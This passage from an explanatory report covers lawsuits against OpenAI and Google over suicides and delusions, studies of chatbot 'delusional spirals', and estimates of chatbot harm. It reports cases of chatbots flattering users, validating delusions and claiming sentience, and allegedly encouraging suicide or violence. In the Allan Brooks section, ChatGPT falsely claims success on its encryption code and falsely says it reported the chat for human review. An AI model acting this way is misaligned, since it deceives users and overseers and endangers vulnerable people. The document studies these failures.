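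OpenAI had not directly responded to the seven suits when it answered the Raines' lawsuit later that month, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI has since argued that ChatGPT is a service, which would put ChatGPT outside product liability law.

The lawyers' memorandum says that these seven suits and the Raines' all concern GPT-4o, and harms that arose in or after April 2025. They blame much the same features:

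- a memory that stores intimate details about the user;
- humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy;
- sycophancy that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions;
- replies that prompt the user to continue the conversation;
- availability at any hour, which lets the chatbot take the place of people.

The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI chose these features to make users dependent, released them without reasonable testing and failed to warn anyone. Most of the features are also useful. For example, the memory feature that recorded Adam's despair can also help a student revise for an exam. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the combination of features was unreasonably dangerous, or that OpenAI could have made it safer without removing what people wanted from it.

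OpenAI's withdrawn sycophantic update can't explain all of these cases. The company released it on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. If sycophancy contributed to his death, the model was too sycophantic even before the update that made the problem widely known.

The agreement among the eight complaints about GPT-4o is also weaker evidence than eight independent findings would be. The Tech Justice Law Project helped write the Raines' original complaint, and the list of dangerous features appears in almost the same words in the Raines' amended complaint and in the memorandum for all eight cases. The plaintiffs' conversations with ChatGPT are independent of one another, so they could be much better evidence of a common fault than the lawyers' descriptions of those conversations.

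### Where the litigation stands

In California, a single judge can manage the preparation of similar lawsuits from different counties, even if they later go to separate trials. The lawyers in the seven November suits asked for this arrangement, with OpenAI's support. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, bringing together 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

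Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. The parties still had to discuss existing disputes over evidence, but they could not file new motions about them. Coordinating the cases saves witnesses from testifying repeatedly and prevents contradictory rulings. It also meant that the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was assigned the ChatGPT product liability cases. In an order reported on 4 August 2026, he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. By then Microsoft was also a defendant.

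The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits as of 1 December. One of the newest is over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. The judge has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which will determine whether the families can use the stricter standards of product liability. In the Character.AI litigation, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but her ruling does not bind a California court. The coordinated cases appear to have had no ruling on the merits and no trial date by the start of December.

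A separate federal case is proceeding over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man in First County Bank's suit. The state case concerns the killing of his mother. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it. His ruling did not address whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

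State governments have also sued OpenAI: Florida in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As examples of harm, they allege that ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

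The states' approach avoids some of the families' difficulties. A claim that a company misled consumers depends mainly on whether what it told them was true, so a state may not have to prove why a particular teenager died. The states' suits also go well beyond chatbots and vulnerable users to cover tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. A state could therefore win without a court deciding whether GPT-4o was dangerous to someone like Adam.

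### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Researchers can pose as distressed teenagers and record a chatbot's replies, but they usually can't read the months of private conversation that precede a real death. Adam Raine's parents could because they had his devices. Their lawsuit quoted from those conversations and disclosed how many messages OpenAI's software had flagged. In its defence, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and cited his own account of suicidal thoughts going back years.

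Courts can also force a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), the judge in a copyright dispute ordered OpenAI to produce collections of 78 million and 10 million chat logs, with users' identities protected. She found that the company had not properly prepared the witness it had chosen to speak for it. She also granted the plaintiffs' request for the journal of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, which had come to light in another lawsuit.

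Similar evidence could resolve some of the disputed points in the suicide cases, such as whether anyone saw Adam's flagged messages and why OpenAI changed its rules. The lawyers in the November suits expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff. But a settlement could end a case before the public sees any of this evidence, as happened with Character.AI.

Until a trial, the public mostly sees the chat excerpts each side has selected. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. OpenAI then quoted its own selection and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. Sealing them protects the privacy of the Raines' late son, but it keeps outsiders from checking when ChatGPT directed him to seek help or what it wrote next.

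Legal documents also describe events in whatever way suits the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, posted the memorandum for the eight cases in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and warned that it was "a partisan presentation". The memorandum also gives Joshua Enneking's age inconsistently, as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

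Lawsuits usually come after the most serious harm has occurred, but in April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within about a week, a California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She knew she was in danger and that a chatbot was involved, whereas Adam's parents learned of his conversations only after he died.

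Other families may never look at the conversations, or may find them but not want a public lawsuit. People whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a doctor have no reason to sue. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots harm or help suicidal users.

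## How do chatbots reinforce delusions?

Three of the seven November 2025 suits against OpenAI, including Allan Brooks's, were mainly about delusions. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's classification adds that the beliefs must not be normal in the person's culture. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations, disorganised speech and trouble coping with daily life.

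Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", a label that clinicians dispute. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compared reported cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis and found that delusions were the only common one. Hallucinations are rare in the reports, and speech mostly stays coherent. People withdraw from their families but become intensely sociable with the chatbot. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "AI-associated delusions".

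The term "AI psychosis" also suggests that the AI caused the illness, when it may only have supplied the content of a delusion that was already developing. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, doubt that this is a new disorder, since people with psychosis have long built the technology of their day into their delusions. Psychiatric writing from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Carlbring and Andersson accept that chatbots differ from books and films in an important way because they reply to the user.

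Naming the problem could also help doctors and researchers. A doctor who knows of it is more likely to ask a newly psychotic patient about chatbots, and researchers need agreed criteria to count cases. Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against a name, and leave open whether the problem should become a diagnosis.

### Allan Brooks and the theory of changing numbers

Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter and divorced father of three from outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He gave his whole chat history to The New York Times, and DT Next reprinted the newspaper's investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over about 300 hours of conversation in 21 days, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

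On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks ChatGPT shifted from accurate explanation to flattery at this point. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts 36 messages between the first question about pi and ChatGPT's announcement that Brooks had "pierced the veil".

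Around midnight, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," it replied. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it said that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Over the next few days, they developed a remark of his into a theory of numbers that change over time, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the imaginary butler in an old joke among his friends.

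Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption. It made little progress and then falsely claimed success. ChatGPT also drafted warnings that the theory could break the codes that protect banks, and on 15 May Brooks sent them to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious, and on 17 May it said that at least one security agency was probably watching him. He started checking the street through his curtains before he went out.

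By this stage ChatGPT had an explanation for almost any evidence against the theory. When Brooks's brother told him he seemed manic and had delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long message arguing that neither was true. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He also asked Google's Gemini a leading question about the theory, and Gemini answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable.

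On 24 May he opened a new conversation with Gemini and asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was. Gemini put the chances at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT said that the discoveries were false. It then told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. ChatGPT could not do this. OpenAI confirmed that to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*.

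Adler analysed 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with automated classifiers. More than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler says OpenAI already had tools that could detect this but had not connected them to anything that would act on the result. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

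It is unclear whether Brooks was clinically delusional. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and noted that he had been using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks kept asking for evidence against his belief and gave up the belief within about an hour of getting some from a source he trusted, so it was less fixed than the manual's definition of a delusion requires. ChatGPT may have sustained the belief mainly by leading him to discount contrary evidence.

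Brooks's case is close to what supporters of low-stakes discovery hope for, because he survived, worked out what had gone wrong and reported it to OpenAI in May, with excerpts from his chats. A support agent eventually replied that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". But according to Adler, most of the company's replies were generic, including advice on personalisation settings, and support staff did not pass the case to the team responsible for user safety. The public learned of the case in August.

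### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas

That same month, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker with a history of mental illness, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. The suit that First County Bank brought for her estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was sane and agreed with him that his mother was using a printer to spy on him and had tried to poison him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings. It also said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards help.

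Soelberg's history makes it more likely that he would have become paranoid even without a chatbot. The estate makes the narrower allegation that ChatGPT confirmed his suspicions of one person, who was not in the conversation and could not answer them.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after about two months of intense conversation with Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, Joel alleges that Gemini convinced his son that it was a sentient superintelligence in love with him and that he had to free it from captivity. Gemini also allegedly told Jonathan that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. O'Brien (2026) reports that Joel also alleges Gemini sent Jonathan to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International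 Airport. Joel says that after the mission failed, Gemini urged his son to kill himself.

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. Even if Gemini did tell Gavalas it was an AI, that may not have helped much, since the alleged delusion was about an AI.

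### How the conversation sustains the belief

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, or as much of it as the model can process. After two weeks of talk about breakthroughs and surveillance, the most likely continuation is another breakthrough. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" for this reason, and says that telling Brooks to get some sleep would have been a "pretty lame" turn in the story for ChatGPT.

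The Times had two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, take over Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT at various points. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, encouraging his discoveries and reminding him to eat. But Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks described it in a new chat. This was a small test on one transcript, but it suggests that the fault was not unique to OpenAI's model and that the earlier conversation accounted for much of the difference.

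At least part of the problem is a value error, in which a model fails to use an ability it has because training has also taught it to please the user and keep to the story. Gemini could judge the theory correctly when given it without the earlier conversation. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have drifted into absurdity, which sounds like a lack of ability may also contribute.

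Training on users' approval, described in the first section, pushes a chatbot toward the story the user wants. Brooks wanted the theory to be true, so he most liked the replies that confirmed it. ChatGPT's memory then carries the belief into new conversations, so a new chat is, as Toner puts it, "actually not fresh". The Times noticed that reports of delusional chats rose around the time OpenAI extended this memory to past chats, though the timing alone doesn't show that memory caused the increase.

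Users contribute by mistaking the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. Brooks got fifty reassurances from one chatbot, all shaped by the same conversation, so together they were little more evidence than the first, and much weaker than reassurances from fifty mathematicians who had each checked the work. His friends' excitement added little because it was based on screenshots of the same chat.

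In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe a similar process as an "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, tailors content to them and validates beliefs without testing them. They present this as a framework for research.

### A rational user can spiral too

Even careful thinkers may be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a mathematical model of a user who never makes a mistake in reasoning. She is Bayesian, meaning she revises her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants.

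Suppose she wonders whether her new theory is sound, and in fact it isn't. In each round of conversation:

1. She states an opinion, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. If she is 60% confident, she says the theory is sound 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each one has a 3/5 chance of favouring the theory if the theory is sound, and a 2/5 chance if it is not.
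3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up.
4. She updates her confidence.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of its replies and impartial in the rest. At first the user assumes that it is always impartial. If she starts at 50% and hears one favourable report, her confidence that the theory is sound becomes

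$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

A second favourable report takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. Once favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by 12, she is more than 99% sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because 60% of the reports go against a false theory. With a sycophantic one, the first favourable report makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again. That brings another favourable report, even though the chatbot is not steering her toward any particular belief.

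Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They called a spiral "catastrophic" if the simulated user became at least 99% confident of a falsehood. The rate of catastrophic spirals was close to zero with an impartial chatbot, significantly higher when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and 50% when all were. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage than one that did so to agree with the user.

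Banning false statements helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. With the numbers above, an impartial chatbot reports favourable evidence 40% of the time if the theory is false. If the user has just said she believes the theory, a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot can report favourable evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces is favourable, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An average round therefore moves her towards the false belief.

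The researchers also tried warning the user, so that she knew the chatbot might be flattering her and estimated how often from its replies. Catastrophic spirals became much less common, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to spot. When the sycophantic chatbot also had to be truthful, its flattery was harder to detect, and it misled her more often than one that lied. Brooks was suspicious too, and when he once asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become, it answered, "Guilty as charged, Captain."

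If a user starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, and understands how the chatbot behaves, probability theory limits how often it can mislead her. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. This is still a concern because even a small fraction of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users is a great many people.

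Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that 50% to 70% of real models' replies are sycophantic, based on a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions. Au Yeung and colleagues report that models in the same benchmark abandoned a correct answer to match a user's mistake 14.66% of the time. That behavior is closer to what happens in a delusional spiral, and its rate is still above the 10% at which the simulated harm was already significant.

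The model leaves out a good deal, since its user cannot learn from a brother, a second chatbot or the experts' silence, and she never gets tired or lonely. It proves that flattery can mislead someone who reasons perfectly, so it is unfair to assume that people who spiral into delusion must be foolish. It can't show how much flattery contributed to any real case.

### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

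*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real delusional spirals. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

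The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up a list of 28 behaviours, and had another language model label every message. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories like Brooks's, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. More than 70% of chatbot messages counted as sycophantic, but that figure is less informative because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which good counsellors also do.

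In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to romance.

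The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Moore and colleagues checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% in one place and one-third in another.

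Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed almost the same messages in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to find out whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other. They estimated how far each delusional message raised the odds of later ones from the user or the chatbot, and how quickly the effect faded. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user.

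A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of its next message being delusional, while the user's raised those odds by about a quarter. This fits Brooks's transcript, where ChatGPT had written more than nine-tenths of the text it was continuing.

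If Mehta and colleagues are right, sycophancy only partly explains how chatbots reinforce delusions, and a chatbot that flattered less might still keep a delusion going once it had endorsed it. Developers would need to test both whether a model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

Their method shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user says next, but not that they cause it. Something the logs don't record, such as a week without sleep, could have caused both. An experiment could test whether the chatbot's messages have an effect, but it would mean deliberately drawing people into delusions.

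The sample is a more basic limitation. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their study therefore can't show how common spirals are, which the next section covers. It also can't show which of the 28 behaviours are dangerous, because it has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm. GPT-4o may have told many such people, too, that their ideas would change the world. The two papers also don't independently confirm each other, since they rely on largely the same logs.

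### Simulated patients

Researchers can avoid self-selection, and the risk to real people, by simulating users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier paper by Au Yeung and others, tested chatbots in 12-turn conversations, based on cases in the press, in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional. Every model reinforced the delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, as one would expect if the cause were a value error rather than a lack of ability.

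Later studies use longer or more varied conversations. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language increased turn by turn among simulated users who were prone to it, and stayed level or declined slightly in a control group talking to the same models. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows 15 models through a simulated 30-day decline into psychosis. The models showed four patterns of behaviour, each harmful in a different way, so a single average score could hide these differences.

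Unlike collections of real logs, these tests can compare models on identical conversations. But whoever writes the simulated patient decides how the patient reacts. If the script has the patient grow more delusional whatever the chatbot says, the test measures the chatbot's replies but not their effect on a person. *DelusionEval* (2026) instead uses 677 conversation histories from 18 real users and scores how chatbots respond to them. These conversations are realistic but fixed, so the test can't show whether a more sceptical reply would have changed the user's mind.

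## How much of the harm did the chatbots cause?

Nobody can rerun a conversation with a better reply to see whether the user would have lived. To work out how much harm chatbots cause, researchers would have to estimate how many users in crisis talk to one, how often it answers them badly, and how often a bad answer changes the outcome.

The number of deaths chatbots cause depends heavily on how often a bad reply changes what a user does. Suppose, for illustration, that a million suicidal people write to a chatbot each week and 5% of them get a bad reply. If one in 10,000 of those replies leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, the chatbot causes 5 deaths a week, or 260 a year. At one in 1,000, it causes 2,600 a year. There is reasonable public evidence on how many users are in crisis, little on how often the replies are bad, and almost none on how often bad replies change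 the outcome.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so we can convert these percentages into numbers of people.

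| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the percentages stayed the same, that would mean 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups.

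OpenAI warns that these are early estimates and "may change materially". Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The conversations are so rare that false alarms can outnumber the real cases. For example, suppose 1,000 users in every million are suicidal, and a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag 999 people who are not suicidal, and its count of 1,899 will be almost twice the true number. The detector can also miss people who disguise their intentions, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did.

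Even exact figures on how many ChatGPT users are in crisis would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because people can already be in crisis when they start using it. A US government survey in 2023 found that 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide.

Many more people use chatbots for ordinary distress. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had asked an AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 19.2%, or about 8 million people, in November 2025, though the questions differed slightly. The growth seems to have come from occasional users, since between 8% and 9% of all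 the young people surveyed asked for such advice at least monthly in both surveys. Among adults, estimates of use for mental health support range from 24% to 47% in the surveys that *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* compares.

In the November survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody about it. Parents and doctors therefore often have no reason to ask about a chatbot, which helps explain why the harm can go unrecognized for so long.

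Average use is a poor guide to the users most at risk. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI's first figures on teenagers, from October 2026, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But 2% of every million teenagers is 20,000, and Raine was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

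### How often is the reply bad?

OpenAI has published much less about this. It estimated that its October 2025 model and other new safeguards had cut by 65% the rate at which replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards. It did not publish the rates before and after, though it must have estimated them to calculate the change. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people in the suicide row got one reply a week, 84,000 replies a week would still fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

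The company did publish absolute scores, but it chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are also unrepresentative, because they came from people whom chatbots had allegedly harmed.

It's also not always obvious which replies are bad. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether to keep a suicidal person talking or press them to call someone.

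### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The World Health Organization (WHO) put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to UN News (2025). If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at the same rate, and ChatGPT has no effect on them at all, the expected number of deaths is

$$900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{8.9}{100{,}000} \approx 80{,}000 \text{ a year},$$

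or about 1,500 a week. Every one of these people would leave behind a ChatGPT account, and some would have written about their despair in it.

The figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The lowest regional rate in the WHO's data, 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean, would give 36,000 deaths, and Africa's 11.5 would give more than 100,000. The data are also incomplete. Only 86 of the 183 countries covered have death records good enough to use directly, and officials often misclassify suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*.

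People who confide in chatbots are probably already at higher risk of suicide than other users. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, users of a mental health chatbot screened positive for suicidality more often than patients in traditional outpatient mental health care. A high suicide rate among people who confide in chatbots would therefore not prove that the chatbots had raised it.

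A list of cases can't show that chatbots have increased suicide overall. The coordinated California proceeding had 33 lawsuits by December 2026, and not all of them concern suicides. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 3%, it would cause or prevent about 2,400 deaths a year. The list of lawsuits might look much as it does now in either case, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

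An experiment measuring deaths is not feasible either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% increase in deaths, researchers would need to follow about 200 million people with the chatbot and 200 million without it for a year, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates.

The base rate shows that the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total effect. It is sometimes used to dismiss the cases altogether, which is a mistake because the total effect could still be large. A product that killed 2,400 people a year would be very dangerous, even if it raised the overall suicide rate by only a few per cent.

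### What psychiatric records show

Hospital records are less selective than lawsuits because hospitals keep notes on every patient. In Denmark, a group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search, which allowed for misspellings, found 181 notes on 126 patients, PsyPost reports. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, including 11 with worsened delusions.

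About 0.07% of the patients in the Danish study had notes suggesting that a chatbot had made them worse. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because a case appears in the records only if someone mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. Such notes became more common over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Awareness can also lead to overcounting, if a doctor who has read about AI psychosis blames a chatbot for a relapse that would have happened anyway.

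*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the search found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which supports the view that people with psychosis build the technology of their day into their beliefs.

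Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with only 3 of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for harmless purposes, such as finding recipes. Early psychosis may therefore be an especially risky time to talk to a chatbot. But people in early psychosis also search hard for explanations of strange experiences, so the illness may lead them to use the chatbot.

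The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had apparently set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. If these judgements are right, chatbots mostly make an existing or emerging illness worse. That can still be serious, since a mild delusion and one that leads to violence may begin in the same way.

Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits reports that the model was sycophantic. But more than half of the study period also came after the release, and far more people were using chatbots by then. They also think their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. The comparison is weak because the hospital's percentage covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover either all users in a week or individual messages.

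*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that 102 clearly described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had confirmed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 45% described what seemed to be a first episode of mental illness.

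These people had come forward to report harm, so the percentages can't be applied to other users, and Morrin and colleagues present the results only as an early signal. The reports are more useful for showing how much accounts of harm depend on who gives them. The share reporting isolation was 54 percentage points higher among relatives and friends than among users. Either the relatives and friends were describing worse cases, or the users hadn't noticed how far they had withdrawn.

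### Surveys and trials

Depression and loneliness are common enough to study in surveys of the general population. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). Among daily AI users, 32% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. The researchers say their results are consistent with AI making people depressed, with depressed people turning to AI, or with neither.

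The reasons people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that overall use was unrelated to depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. But students who used AI for programming or help with writing also had more symptoms, by a slightly larger margin. Few people would conclude that programming with AI causes depression, so the companionship result should be interpreted with the same caution.

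In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain either change.

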